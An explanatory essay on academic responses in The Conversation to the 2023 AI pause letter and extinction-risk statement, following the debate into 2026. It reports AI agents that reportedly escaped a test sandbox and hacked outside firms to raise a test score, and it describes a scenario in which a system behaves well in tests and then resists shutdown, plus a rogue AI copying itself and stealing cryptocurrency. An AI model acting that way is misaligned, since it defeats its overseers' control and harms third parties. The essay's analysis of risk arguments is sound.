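# How academics writing in The Conversation answered the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction-risk statement

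## The two statements and the outlet that published the replies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Both organisations are non-profits that work on the risks of advanced AI, and both invited prominent people to sign. The two texts made headlines and drew replies from academics, many of which appeared in The Conversation, a website where academics write the articles and journalists edit them.

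The academics disagreed. One had signed the March letter and defended it. Others responded to the letter by asking how a government could regulate AI at all. After the May statement, a professor of AI objected that nobody had explained how extinction would happen, while other critics doubted the motives of the company heads who had signed, or worried that the subject drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. The responses differed partly because the academics disagreed about the technology and partly because the two texts contain different requests to different audiences, so a good objection to one may not apply to the other at all.

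### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023. About a week earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its newest large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Press reports of the letter began on 29 March, which is why some articles give that date. Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

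The letter's central demand is that all AI labs "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Training is the long and expensive computation that produces a model, as distinct from selling or using an existing one. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs did not stop quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The objection that companies will never stop voluntarily does not address this second request.

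The institute had plans for the six months. Labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors to check them, so that any system which followed the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers were meanwhile to speed up work on a long list of institutions:

- new regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
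- watermarks and similar tools to tell synthetic material from real
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research
- bodies able to cope with economic and political disruption

The institute conceded in its FAQ that nobody could build all that in six months, and presented the pause as a way to "channel the political will" for work that would take longer.

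The request was narrower than its critics sometimes supposed. The institute wanted to pause only the training of models "more powerful than GPT-4", not AI research in general, and it did not ask anyone to withdraw products already on the market. It reckoned that only "a very small pool of actors" could train such models. The letter gives no test for whether a model is more powerful than GPT-4, but the FAQ, published nine days later, suggested using the total computation that goes into a training run as a proxy for power and applying the pause above some threshold. The institute cited precedents in technologies that societies had already held back, such as human cloning, and in the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists and officials drew up rules for research on recombinant DNA after researchers had halted their experiments.

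Much of the letter's case rests on four rhetorical questions: should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth, automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of their civilisation? The institute answers that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It gives no probability or sequence of events with any of the questions. More of the support is in the footnotes, which cite a mix of sources. One note lists both a well-known critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

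The questions also mix two kinds of concern. Propaganda and untruth are among what writers on the subject call present harms, the damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, false information, loss of privacy and exploited labour. Replacement and loss of control belong to existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of irreversible damage to civilisation. Under this definition, a future in which people survive but can never again govern themselves would be an existential catastrophe. The pause letter does not use the word "extinction".

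Two other terms recur throughout the debate, and neither has a settled definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. The institute's FAQ defines it more strictly, as systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". A machine that could do an average office worker's job would meet only the looser definition, so two academics who expect the same machines can disagree about whether AGI is near. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Euronews (2025) defines it more loosely, as AI that surpasses human cognitive capabilities, and reports that companies such as Meta also use the word to promote their products.

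Bengio and Russell signed the letter, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the physicist John Hopfield and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The list of prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute issued in May 2023 also includes three research scientists from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies with the most training to pause, are not on the list.

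Signing the pause letter did not mean agreeing with every line. For *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories for their reasons. Many of the 37 experts who answered neither expected nor advocated a pause, and many were not mainly concerned about existential risk. They shared a belief that companies were releasing advanced systems too fast. The group was small and limited to people willing to talk, but it is enough to show that the list of signatures cannot be read as a poll on extinction.

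### Why the signature counts differ

Two articles that The Conversation ran in early April 2023 differ by about a factor of ten on how many people had signed the letter. Rodolfo Ocampo, a PhD student at the University of New South Wales, wrote that it had "some 50,000" signatories, and credited the number to the institute. Stan Karanasios, Olga Kokshagina and Pauline Reinecke put the number at more than 5,000 in an article that the American site Route Fifty reprinted as *Calls to regulate AI are growing louder* (2023).

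The most likely explanation is that one figure counts signatures submitted and the other counts those the institute had displayed. The letter spread on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters added people who had never signed. According to a notice quoted in Brandon Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, the institute was still collecting signatures but had paused "their appearance on the letter" while its vetting caught up. The list then had just over 1,100 names. Neither April article explains its figure, so this remains an inference, but it fits the later totals. The institute showed 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023 and 31,810 in August 2026. If 50,000 people had filled in the form by early April, a large share of the entries never passed the checks, which the Future of Life Institute describes as email verification, filters for spam and duplicates,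 and staff review. The figure to use for published signatures is 31,810.

### The extinction statement

The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed to a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The statement gives no probability, date or remedy, and no pathway (a sequence of events by which AI could lead to extinction).

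David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter in order to draw a broader consensus. In a short preface, the center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that it wanted to "open up discussion". It also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared the concern, which requires those experts to know that the others share it. A researcher who worries about extinction but expects colleagues to find the worry eccentric has a reason to keep quiet, and a public list of respected names removes that reason. The statement could do this without persuading anyone, by showing who already shared the concern.

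Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed the extinction-risk statement. So did Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI together. This time the heads of the leading companies signed as well: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, along with AI professors from Chinese universities, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the institute's problem with false names. In the release, its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks people were already grappling with, and asked governments and industry to confront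 the threat to human existence as well.

The pause letter and the extinction statement are open to different objections because the letter demands an action, while the statement only ranks a priority. Critics of the letter can ask whether a pause would work, who would enforce it and what would happen when the six months ran out. These questions don't apply to the statement, since a person could sign it and favour anything from a larger research budget to a worldwide ban. Its critics can instead question whether the risk is real, whether it belongs beside nuclear war, and whether the signatories meant what they signed.

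The difference also helps explain who signed each text. Bengio, Russell and several others signed both. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign the statement without committing their companies to stop anything, which is partly why critics distrusted their signatures. But a company head who believed the statement would also have had good reason to sign it, so we can't infer motive from the signature alone.

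### How The Conversation works

Andrew Jaspan founded The Conversation in Melbourne in March 2011, with support from the business strategist Jack Rejtman and Glyn Davis, then head of the University of Melbourne. It has since grown to ten editions in 14 countries, according to The Conversation's *Who we are*. Each edition's own editor decides what to publish for that region. Universities, foundations, public research bodies and readers fund The Conversation.

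Only academics may write for The Conversation. Its *Global Editorial Guidelines* (2021) require authors to have a formal connection to an accredited university or research body and generally to have reached at least PhD candidature. Except in unusual cases, they may write only on subjects where they have significant research expertise. Editors of the US edition follow the news and approach scholars, though scholars can also pitch. Journalists edit and fact-check the articles, and the lead author must approve the final version, including the headline. Authors must also disclose funding, affiliations and shareholdings that bear on the subject in a declaration next to the article, which is useful in a dispute where one side accuses the other of self-interest.

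AI affects so many fields that academics from many disciplines can be called experts on it. Those who answered the pause letter in April 2023 included specialists in media effects, public health and entrepreneurship, as well as a doctoral student of creative work with AI. They had relevant things to say about regulation or about how people use machines. Their academic titles give them less authority on what future systems will be able to do, and an editor's fact-check does not replace review by other specialists.

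Under The Conversation's guidelines, the views in an article are the personal opinions of its author, so it is nearly always a mistake to write "The Conversation argued". An article may take one side if its author does not leave out inconvenient facts, and editors are supposed to find other serious perspectives over time. For a later article, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, the editors asked five experts that question, and three answered no. Editors generally will not take an article that merely rebuts another one on the site, but they will consider a fresh analysis that reaches the opposite conclusion. This may be why the April 2023 authors respond to the institute and not to each other, even where they plainly disagree.

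### Reprints

Many readers saw these replies outside The Conversation's own site, because it publishes under a Creative Commons licence that lets any outlet reprint an article for free. The Conversation's *Republishing guidelines* require the outlet to credit the authors and The Conversation, and to get the author's approval for any material edits. News agencies also distribute the articles, and the Associated Press sends the US edition's work to thousands of newsrooms every day.

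On 3 April 2023, Fortune reprinted *Audits, ‘soft laws’ and ‘automation bias’* (2023), a three-part piece on regulation by Sundar, Schmit and Villasenor. Scientific American reprinted another of the replies. Gizmodo ran AI professor Nello Cristianini's objection to the extinction statement as *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*, and the South African site Stuff (2023) also carried it. The reprints gave the same arguments more readers, but they aren't evidence that more academics supported them.

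Headlines can change when articles are reprinted. "Slowing down AI development" was described as wise in the original headline of Ocampo's article, and Ocampo writes in the article that the proposal "is not about stopping". On Startup Daily's *Rodolfo Ocampo* page, the reprint's headline is about why it is a good idea to "halt AI development".

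## April 2023: the case for slowing down and the question of how to regulate

Rodolfo Ocampo left Google in 2020 to study responsible AI development, and was researching creative collaboration between people and AI when the pause letter came out. In *I used to work at Google and now I'm an AI researcher*, Ocampo is enthusiastic about the technology and thinks it has already begun "a new era of creativity". Ocampo signed the letter anyway, mainly because of how fast different parts of a society can change, and extinction had little to do with the decision.

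### Fast technology and slow institutions

Ocampo borrows the "pace layers" model from the American writer Stewart Brand, who pictures a civilisation as a stack of layers that change at different speeds. Fashion and commerce, near the top, change quickly, while governance and culture, further down, change slowly. Brand thinks a healthy civilisation needs both: "The fast layers innovate; the slow layers stabilise." Ocampo puts technology between fashion and commerce, and regulation, economic systems, security guardrails and ethical frameworks in the slower layers underneath.

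In Brand's model, a difference in speed lets a society try new things while staying stable. So Ocampo's argument also depends on AI moving fast enough to force changes on the slow layers before they can absorb them. As evidence, Ocampo cites the range of GPT-4's abilities. It had passed legal and medical exams, and OpenAI's own researchers expected models like it to affect some 80% of the US workforce. That figure includes anyone who might see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, so it is weaker than it sounds. Ocampo also points to social media, where companies moved fast and left everyone else to deal with the disruption.

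I find the diagnosis more convincing than the remedy would suggest.

Ocampo doesn't say how fast is too fast, or why six months would help. Legislatures often take years to pass a law, so a pause that short would barely narrow the gap. Ocampo partly concedes this, writing that a moratorium "won't solve everything" and that it "sets the right intention".

The dangers Ocampo lists are personalised phishing, mass-produced disinformation and attacks on the computer systems that control vital infrastructure. None of the argument depends on AI killing anyone, so a reader who thinks existential risk is science fiction could accept every step. Ocampo replies to critics who said the letter overrated AI by arguing that AI will change much of society whether or not it ever reaches superintelligence, and that society should have time to adjust. This is a good reply to people who doubt superintelligence,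 but not to people who thought GPT-4 itself was overrated, because it assumes that large effects will arrive soon.

Another objection was that if the leading labs slowed down, China or some less scrupulous developer would overtake them. Ocampo replied that training such systems is hard, that OpenAI was ahead of Google, Meta and Chinese developers, and that a handful of labs held most of the talent and computing power. Ocampo concluded that rogue groups and governments were unlikely to surpass GPT-4 "in the foreseeable future". This argument depends on how many months OpenAI was ahead, which Ocampo did not estimate. The letter would have frozen only work beyond GPT-4, so everyone behind OpenAI could have kept catching up while OpenAI waited.

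Rivals caught up, though not within six months. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and reported higher scores than GPT-4's on most benchmarks, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. In China, Baidu claimed parity with GPT-4 in October 2023, but a safer date for China catching up is December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3 and reported scores comparable to those of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Ocampo was wrong about the foreseeable future, but probably right that a single six-month pause in 2023 would not have given China the lead.

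### Who would enforce a pause?

Ocampo said almost nothing about enforcement. Stan Karanasios of the University of Queensland, Olga Kokshagina of EDHEC Business School and Pauline Reinecke of the University of Hamburg took up the question in *Calls to regulate AI are growing louder*. They first looked at existing rules and found few. Australia had a National AI Centre and a network to promote responsible practice, but no law specific to AI. The United States relied on existing laws. China wrote rules for particular uses of algorithms, and the three academics thought these rules were precise but likely to become outdated quickly.

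They had a higher opinion of the European Union's draft AI Act and advised Australia to watch it closely. The draft sorted AI by use. It would ban a few uses, such as government social scoring, set legal requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as tools that rank job applicants, and leave the rest largely unregulated. Sorting AI by use does not fit the pause letter well, because the letter is about training. Developers train a model like GPT-4 before anyone has settled on its uses, which can range from ranking job applicants to writing poems.

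Karanasios, Kokshagina and Reinecke judged that a global moratorium, the letter's main demand, would be "difficult to enforce, but not impossible", but they didn't say how it could be enforced. They proposed that governments work with industry to develop a global framework, which they hoped would prevent a race to the bottom and a struggle for dominance between states and technology companies. They also agreed with the institute that "unelected tech leaders" should not make society's decisions about AI. Working with industry is compatible with that principle only if governments keep the final say, and the article doesn't explain how they would keep it when the companies hold most of the expertise.

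In *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, Tim Juvshik, a philosopher at Clemson University, gave a reason to expect voluntary restraint to fail. A free rider benefits from other people's restraint without exercising any. If every lab but one paused, everyone would be somewhat safer, including the lab that carried on, and that lab would also gain on its rivals. Each lab can work this out, so each has a reason to continue whatever it believes about the danger. Juvshik concluded that "good intentions won't be enough" and that governments had to regulate.

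National regulation only moves the free-rider problem from labs to countries. In a passage that appears in DP Tribune's *AI Exemplifies The ‘Free Rider’ Problem* (2023), Juvshik wrote that China and Japan "could ride free" if the United States restrained its own labs. Ocampo's point about OpenAI's lead partly answers the worry about China, but not the worry about other American labs, which were much closer behind.

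The US edition's panel on regulation, by Sundar and colleagues, included a different case for rules. i-HLS's *Experts Explain Why It's Difficult to Regulate AI* summarises it as a call to regulate because human imagination had got out of proportion, not because the technology was out of control. Excited media coverage had fed irrational beliefs about what AI could do, and those beliefs strengthened "automation bias", the tendency to relax one's guard when a machine performs a task. If that is the problem, a pause would do little to fix it, since people could already put too much trust in the models on sale. Warnings and disclosure rules would address it more directly.

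### What followed the letter

The labs did not pause. Six months after the letter, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed it, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and noted that no new laws had passed, in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). In the same piece, another signatory, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was more pleased. He had wanted to make experts' fears known and see how people reacted, and he called the results "mindblowing". A year after the letter, the institute's executive director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had if anything sped up.

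Governments did more than the labs. Aguirre could point to an executive order from President Biden that required developers to share safety test results, a declaration on AI safety by 28 countries at a British summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, 15 months after Biden signed it. Ocampo's slow layers were changing, but without the extra time a pause would have given them.

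Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei's company would have had to stop work under the letter, so his verdict should be treated with some caution. His argument is still a serious objection to a pause for technical research, but it has less force against Ocampo, who wanted the time for institutions and public debate, neither of which needed a more capable model to study.

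The EU's law changed considerably before it was adopted. Legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models, which are models like GPT-4 that have many uses. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. This resembles the training-computation threshold that the Future of Life Institute had suggested in its FAQ, but crossing the Act's threshold brings obligations rather than a halt. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

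These are real powers, but the Commission can use them only if it knows what has happened. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how uncertain the scope of that duty is. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software repository, and LawAI thinks this uncertainty may partly explain why.

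In the United States, most of the binding rules came from the states. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI, which Amodei described in June 2026 as transparency legislation that no longer went far enough. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) calls the general difficulty the "pacing problem", in which innovation outstrips the capacity to regulate. Ocampo made much the same point in 2023, and it has held up better than the reply about China.

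### The 2026 calls to slow down

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Three years after the pause letter, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

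A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories feared that automated research could speed up AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). This is the free-rider problem that Juvshik describes.

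The staff asked for less than the Future of Life Institute had. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. The request doesn't specify what danger would justify using the tools, or who would decide. That probably made it easier to sign, but it also means a government could grant the request in full without ever slowing development.

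Amodei went further in September, citing the OpenAI incident and drastically faster AI progress since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Amodei's essay proposed outside evaluators embedded in every frontier company, shared limits among democracies on the pace of progress, and talks with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. In an earlier letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers had pressed the labs to coordinate. Washington was much less receptive, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as "slamming into political intransigence".

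The most detailed objection was about enforcement. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answered that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and threatens heavy fines. Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators, arguing that they would depend on the AI industry if it paid them well, and would eventually apply for engineering jobs if they earned a fifth of what the engineers beside them did.

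Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, goes some way to meet this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but now outlines legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five parts:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally
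- mandatory testing by government or licensed third parties, with power to block training as well as release
- embedded evaluators in every frontier company
- a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to improve later ones
- limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry

Amodei's reason for wanting a law is Juvshik's: even if most companies behave safely, a single one that breaks ranks can endanger everybody.

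Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested for the law. It also put off training its next model from November to January. These steps involve some sacrifice and go beyond anything a leading lab did in response to the 2023 letter, but Anthropic set these limits itself and can lift them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments.

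David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed the plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to suit the established companies. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he also said the scheme could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This second objection seems misplaced, since according to Parekh the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

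China is the harder problem. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a sizeable part of that lead, and could do so again with each new generation of models. Amodei proposes combining the limits with tighter export controls on chips, blocks on Chinese access to data centres abroad and better protection against theft. His plan needs governments to maintain a lead that Ocampo could treat as a fact in 2023.

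Eleven weeks after the first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement, only a voluntary accord the labs had signed at the White House. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

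## 31 May 2023 onward: is the danger specified, plausible and sincerely stated?

Within days of the extinction statement, The Conversation ran two articles that questioned the danger. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, complained that nobody had explained how extinction would happen. Michael Timothy Bennett, an AGI researcher, found the danger implausible and was suspicious of some of the people warning about it.

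### A danger without a pathway

In *If we're going to label AI an 'extinction risk', we need to clarify how it could happen*, Cristianini said he had met many of the signatories and thought they meant well. But he objected that extinction is a very specific event and they had offered no scenario in which it happens. He looked for one on the Center for AI Safety's website, which listed eight broad categories of risk, including weaponisation, manipulation of the news, people losing the ability to govern themselves, and help for oppressive regimes. He could see only weaponisation leading to extinction, and even there he wanted more detail, because the center seemed mainly worried about chemical weapons, which are already banned. For the other risks, he put the burden of proof on those making the claim.

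The ban is little comfort, since a treaty does not restrain a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But Cristianini's larger point stands. That attack killed 13 people, and because gas does not reproduce, it is hard to see how anyone could kill a whole species with it.

Cristianini's examples make the center's list look milder than it was. According to a repost titled *8 Examples of AI Risk*, the list also included proxy gaming, in which a system with a flawed objective meets it in ways its makers never wanted. This is one of the main reasons researchers give for thinking people could lose control of AI. Still, naming a category of risk does not describe a pathway, and Cristianini was right that the center had not yet described one.

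*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), released a few weeks later by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, sorts the dangers by cause: malicious use, competition between companies or countries, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue AIs" that pursue goals of their own. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter 11* presented the paper as an answer to the question "why exactly is AI such a risk?"

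The most detailed pathway concerns engineered pandemics. A biotechnology company shares an AI model with approved researchers, and the model leaks. Extremists who have failed for years to make a virus use it to design one, obtain the materials and plan the release. The virus incubates for so long that it infects millions before anyone notices. Hendrycks and colleagues support some of these steps with evidence. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skills and access to create new pathogens, and they note that the cost of gene synthesis halves about every 15 months. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery AI system to reward toxicity. In six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX.

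They tell five such stories in all, and none ends in extinction.

| Story | What goes wrong | Where the story stops |
|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism | Extremists use a leaked model to make a virus | Millions of people die |
| Automated warfare | A false alarm sets off retaliation between automated militaries | Both sides are devastated |
| Autonomous economy | Businesses hand over decisions until people can no longer take them back | AI systems pursue their own goals, with unspecified "catastrophic consequences" |
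| Weak safety culture | Executives brush aside their risk officer's warnings | Terrorists steal nuclear and biological secrets |
| Treacherous turn | A system behaves well in tests, then protects itself against shutdown | It is free to harm or kill people who get in its way |

Part of the explanation is that Hendrycks and colleagues were writing about existential risk, which includes catastrophes that people survive. But the signatories had signed a statement about "extinction", and Cristianini had asked about that. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately kept the virus story vague to avoid inspiring anyone. That precaution is sensible, but it means a full answer to Cristianini might be unsafe to publish.

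The most specific route to extinction in any of these articles comes from a sceptic. In a blog post, *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence*, Love (2016) played down the threat from superintelligent machines, and a later version appeared in The Conversation that autumn. Love asks readers to imagine that an AI had controlled the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. A reactor melts down, the power grid fails, and the AI infers a Soviet attack. The president orders it to stand down, but in a shaky voice, which the AI takes as a sign of coercion. It launches the missiles, and humanity ends. Love concluded that AI is more likely to destroy us through incompetence than malice, which is no reason to worry less. The scenario specifies every step, though whether a nuclear war would really kill everyone is a separate question.

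Hendrycks and colleagues instead put the burden on developers to show that a system is safe before they start training it. They argue that nobody needs evidence that a gun is loaded to refuse Russian roulette. They would accept an existential risk of, for example, under 0.001% per century. This is compatible with Cristianini's request, since people who predict extinction should explain how it would happen even if developers of powerful systems must also give some reason to think those systems are safe.

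I think the paper meets about half of Cristianini's demand. It gives causes and intermediate steps but usually leaves out the last step, from a terrible event to everyone's death. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) starts from a similar complaint, that discussions of AI risk often lack concrete causal pathways from hazard to harm.

### Slow learners and software minds

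Bennett's objection is more basic, because a detailed account of the danger is no use if the machine it describes could never exist. His article, *No, AI probably won't kill us all*, opens by describing ChatGPT as more a product than a research breakthrough. GPT-3 had offered many of the same abilities in 2020, but the public could not easily use it then. Bennett called the models behind ChatGPT "slow learners" because they needed immense amounts of data to form concepts that a person can put together from a few examples. He thought they were not even close to a superintelligence that might threaten humanity.

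Bennett may well be right about how the models learn, but it matters less than he suggests. Slow learning makes a model expensive to train but does not limit what the finished model can do. Its owner can also run thousands of copies without training it again. A machine does not have to be good at everything to be dangerous, either. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI able to hack computers or create bioweapons would be a serious threat even if it couldn't iron a shirt.

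Bennett next challenged the assumption that enough intelligence brings limitless power. "If this was true, more scientists would be billionaires," he wrote. There is a real argument behind this, because plans need money, equipment and other people's cooperation, and intelligence does not guarantee any of these. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare species. An unarmed person would lose a fight with a tiger, yet people decide whether tigers survive. Neither comparison settles much. The differences in intelligence between scientists are tiny beside the gap that worries the signatories, and humans came to dominate tigers over thousands of years and in large societies.

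Bennett's argument also doesn't address the scenarios in which nobody has to seize power. In the warfare and economy scenarios, generals and managers gradually hand control to AI because their rivals are doing the same. An AI could gain great power that way without being especially clever.

Bennett's last argument is philosophical. He says human thinking takes place in a body and a physical environment, which limit it. He compares the idea of a "software mind" unconstrained by hardware to 17th-century dualism, the view that mind and body are separable, and thinks it fits poorly with current theories of the mind. But a program in a data centre is physical and can affect the world through networks, payments and people, so the criticism is fair only against someone who pictures AI as immaterial. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a rogue system could copy itself to poorly monitored data centres,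 steal cryptocurrency and hire people to do physical work.

The hardware is also a weakness, since someone can switch it off or refuse to sell it. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this when they propose that governments track advanced chips much as they track uranium. Bennett is right that physical limits matter, and they may be the best means of control available, but they don't show that the danger isn't real.

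He concluded that AI was not an "imminent" existential threat, a more modest claim than these arguments might suggest. His headline also contains the word "probably". The signatories gave no date, so he and they could both have been right.

### Who gains from the warning?

Bennett also argued that money explained why the alarm had come so suddenly. Almost everything needed to build ChatGPT was in published research, so competitors could copy it, and he expected free alternatives to flood the market soon. He cited a memo, reportedly leaked from Google, titled "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", in which "moat" means a lasting defence against competitors. A company without a technical moat might want a legal one, and at the White House Sam Altman had suggested that the government license those it trusted to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said that licences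 "are a kinda moat". Bennett concluded that rushed regulation would favour established companies and stifle small and open-source rivals.

Love had already voiced this suspicion in the 2016 article, before ChatGPT existed. The article followed a speech by Stephen Hawking on 19 October. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* (2016) has the transcript. Love wrote that technology leaders enjoyed the idea that their work could end history because it flattered them. Love made a similar charge against academics, writing that talk of an existential threat attracted "generous funding" and a chance to mix with the technology elite.

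The incentive Bennett described was real, and part of his forecast came true. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3, for example, was free to download. But his theory explains only some of the signatures, because many signatories were academics with no model to sell. The Center for AI Safety lists the climate scientist Alan Robock, the cryptographer Martin Hellman and Andrew Barto, an emeritus professor who helped found reinforcement learning. CNN (2023) reported that an academic, David Krueger, had first proposed the statement. Some of the professors had industry ties, such as David Silver, whose entry names both Google DeepMind and University College London, but most would have gained nothing from a licence for OpenAI.

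Mostaque, whom Bennett quoted on the commercial value of licences, also signed the warning. The argument about commercial interests applies equally to sceptics. Bennett cited Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, as a sceptic about AI doom who wanted models to be open. Meta gave its models away and had as much to lose from licensing as OpenAI had to gain.

A person's motive for making a claim cannot settle whether it is true. Insurance companies profit from the fear of floods, but floods still happen. But motive can affect how far to trust someone's word. This matters more for the extinction statement than for most texts, because the statement offers a list of names and no argument. Readers had good reason to discount the signatures of company heads, and less reason to discount Barto's. Bennett's argument about motive does not address the scenarios that Hendrycks and colleagues published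 afterwards. Similarly, David Sacks's complaint that Dario Amodei's 2026 plan was regulatory capture might be true even if Amodei is right about the danger.

### Five experts in October 2025

More than two years after the statement, The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk. Their answers appeared on 5 October 2025. Three said no and two said yes.

- **Aaron Snoswell** (no) called current systems "stochastic parrots" that match patterns in a brittle way, and thought the real risk was people making poor choices about how to build and use them.
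- **Sarah Vivienne Bentley** (no) pointed out that humans write, fund and regulate AI, so any threat would be human.
- **Simon Coghlan** (no) saw little evidence that a superintelligence was coming soon, because language models lack a reliable grasp of logic, facts and concepts. Coghlan also worried about distraction from present harms.
- **Niusha Shafiabady** (yes) argued that leading models were quickly becoming more general, which makes large-scale misuse likelier and human control weaker.
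- **Seyedali Mirjalili** (yes) feared militarisation and pervasive surveillance, and thought people were more likely to destroy civilisation with AI than AI was to do it by itself.

The reasons matter more than the three-to-two split, because five people chosen by editors are not a representative sample and some of them disagree mainly about words. Mirjalili and Bentley both think the danger lies in what people do with AI, but only Mirjalili calls that an existential risk from AI. Hendrycks and colleagues would agree with Mirjalili, since three of their four causes of catastrophe start with human decisions.

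Snoswell and Shafiabady disagree about the technology. Snoswell described recent progress as incremental, unsustainable and inherently limited. Shafiabady expected abilities to keep growing and cited surveys in which machine-learning researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level outcome this century was about 5%. Shafiabady also quoted the extinction statement, which is the closest any of these articles comes to defending it. Snoswell answered no despite having been on a team with an OpenAI research grant, so funding does not reliably predict which side an expert takes.

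### What the models can do in 2026

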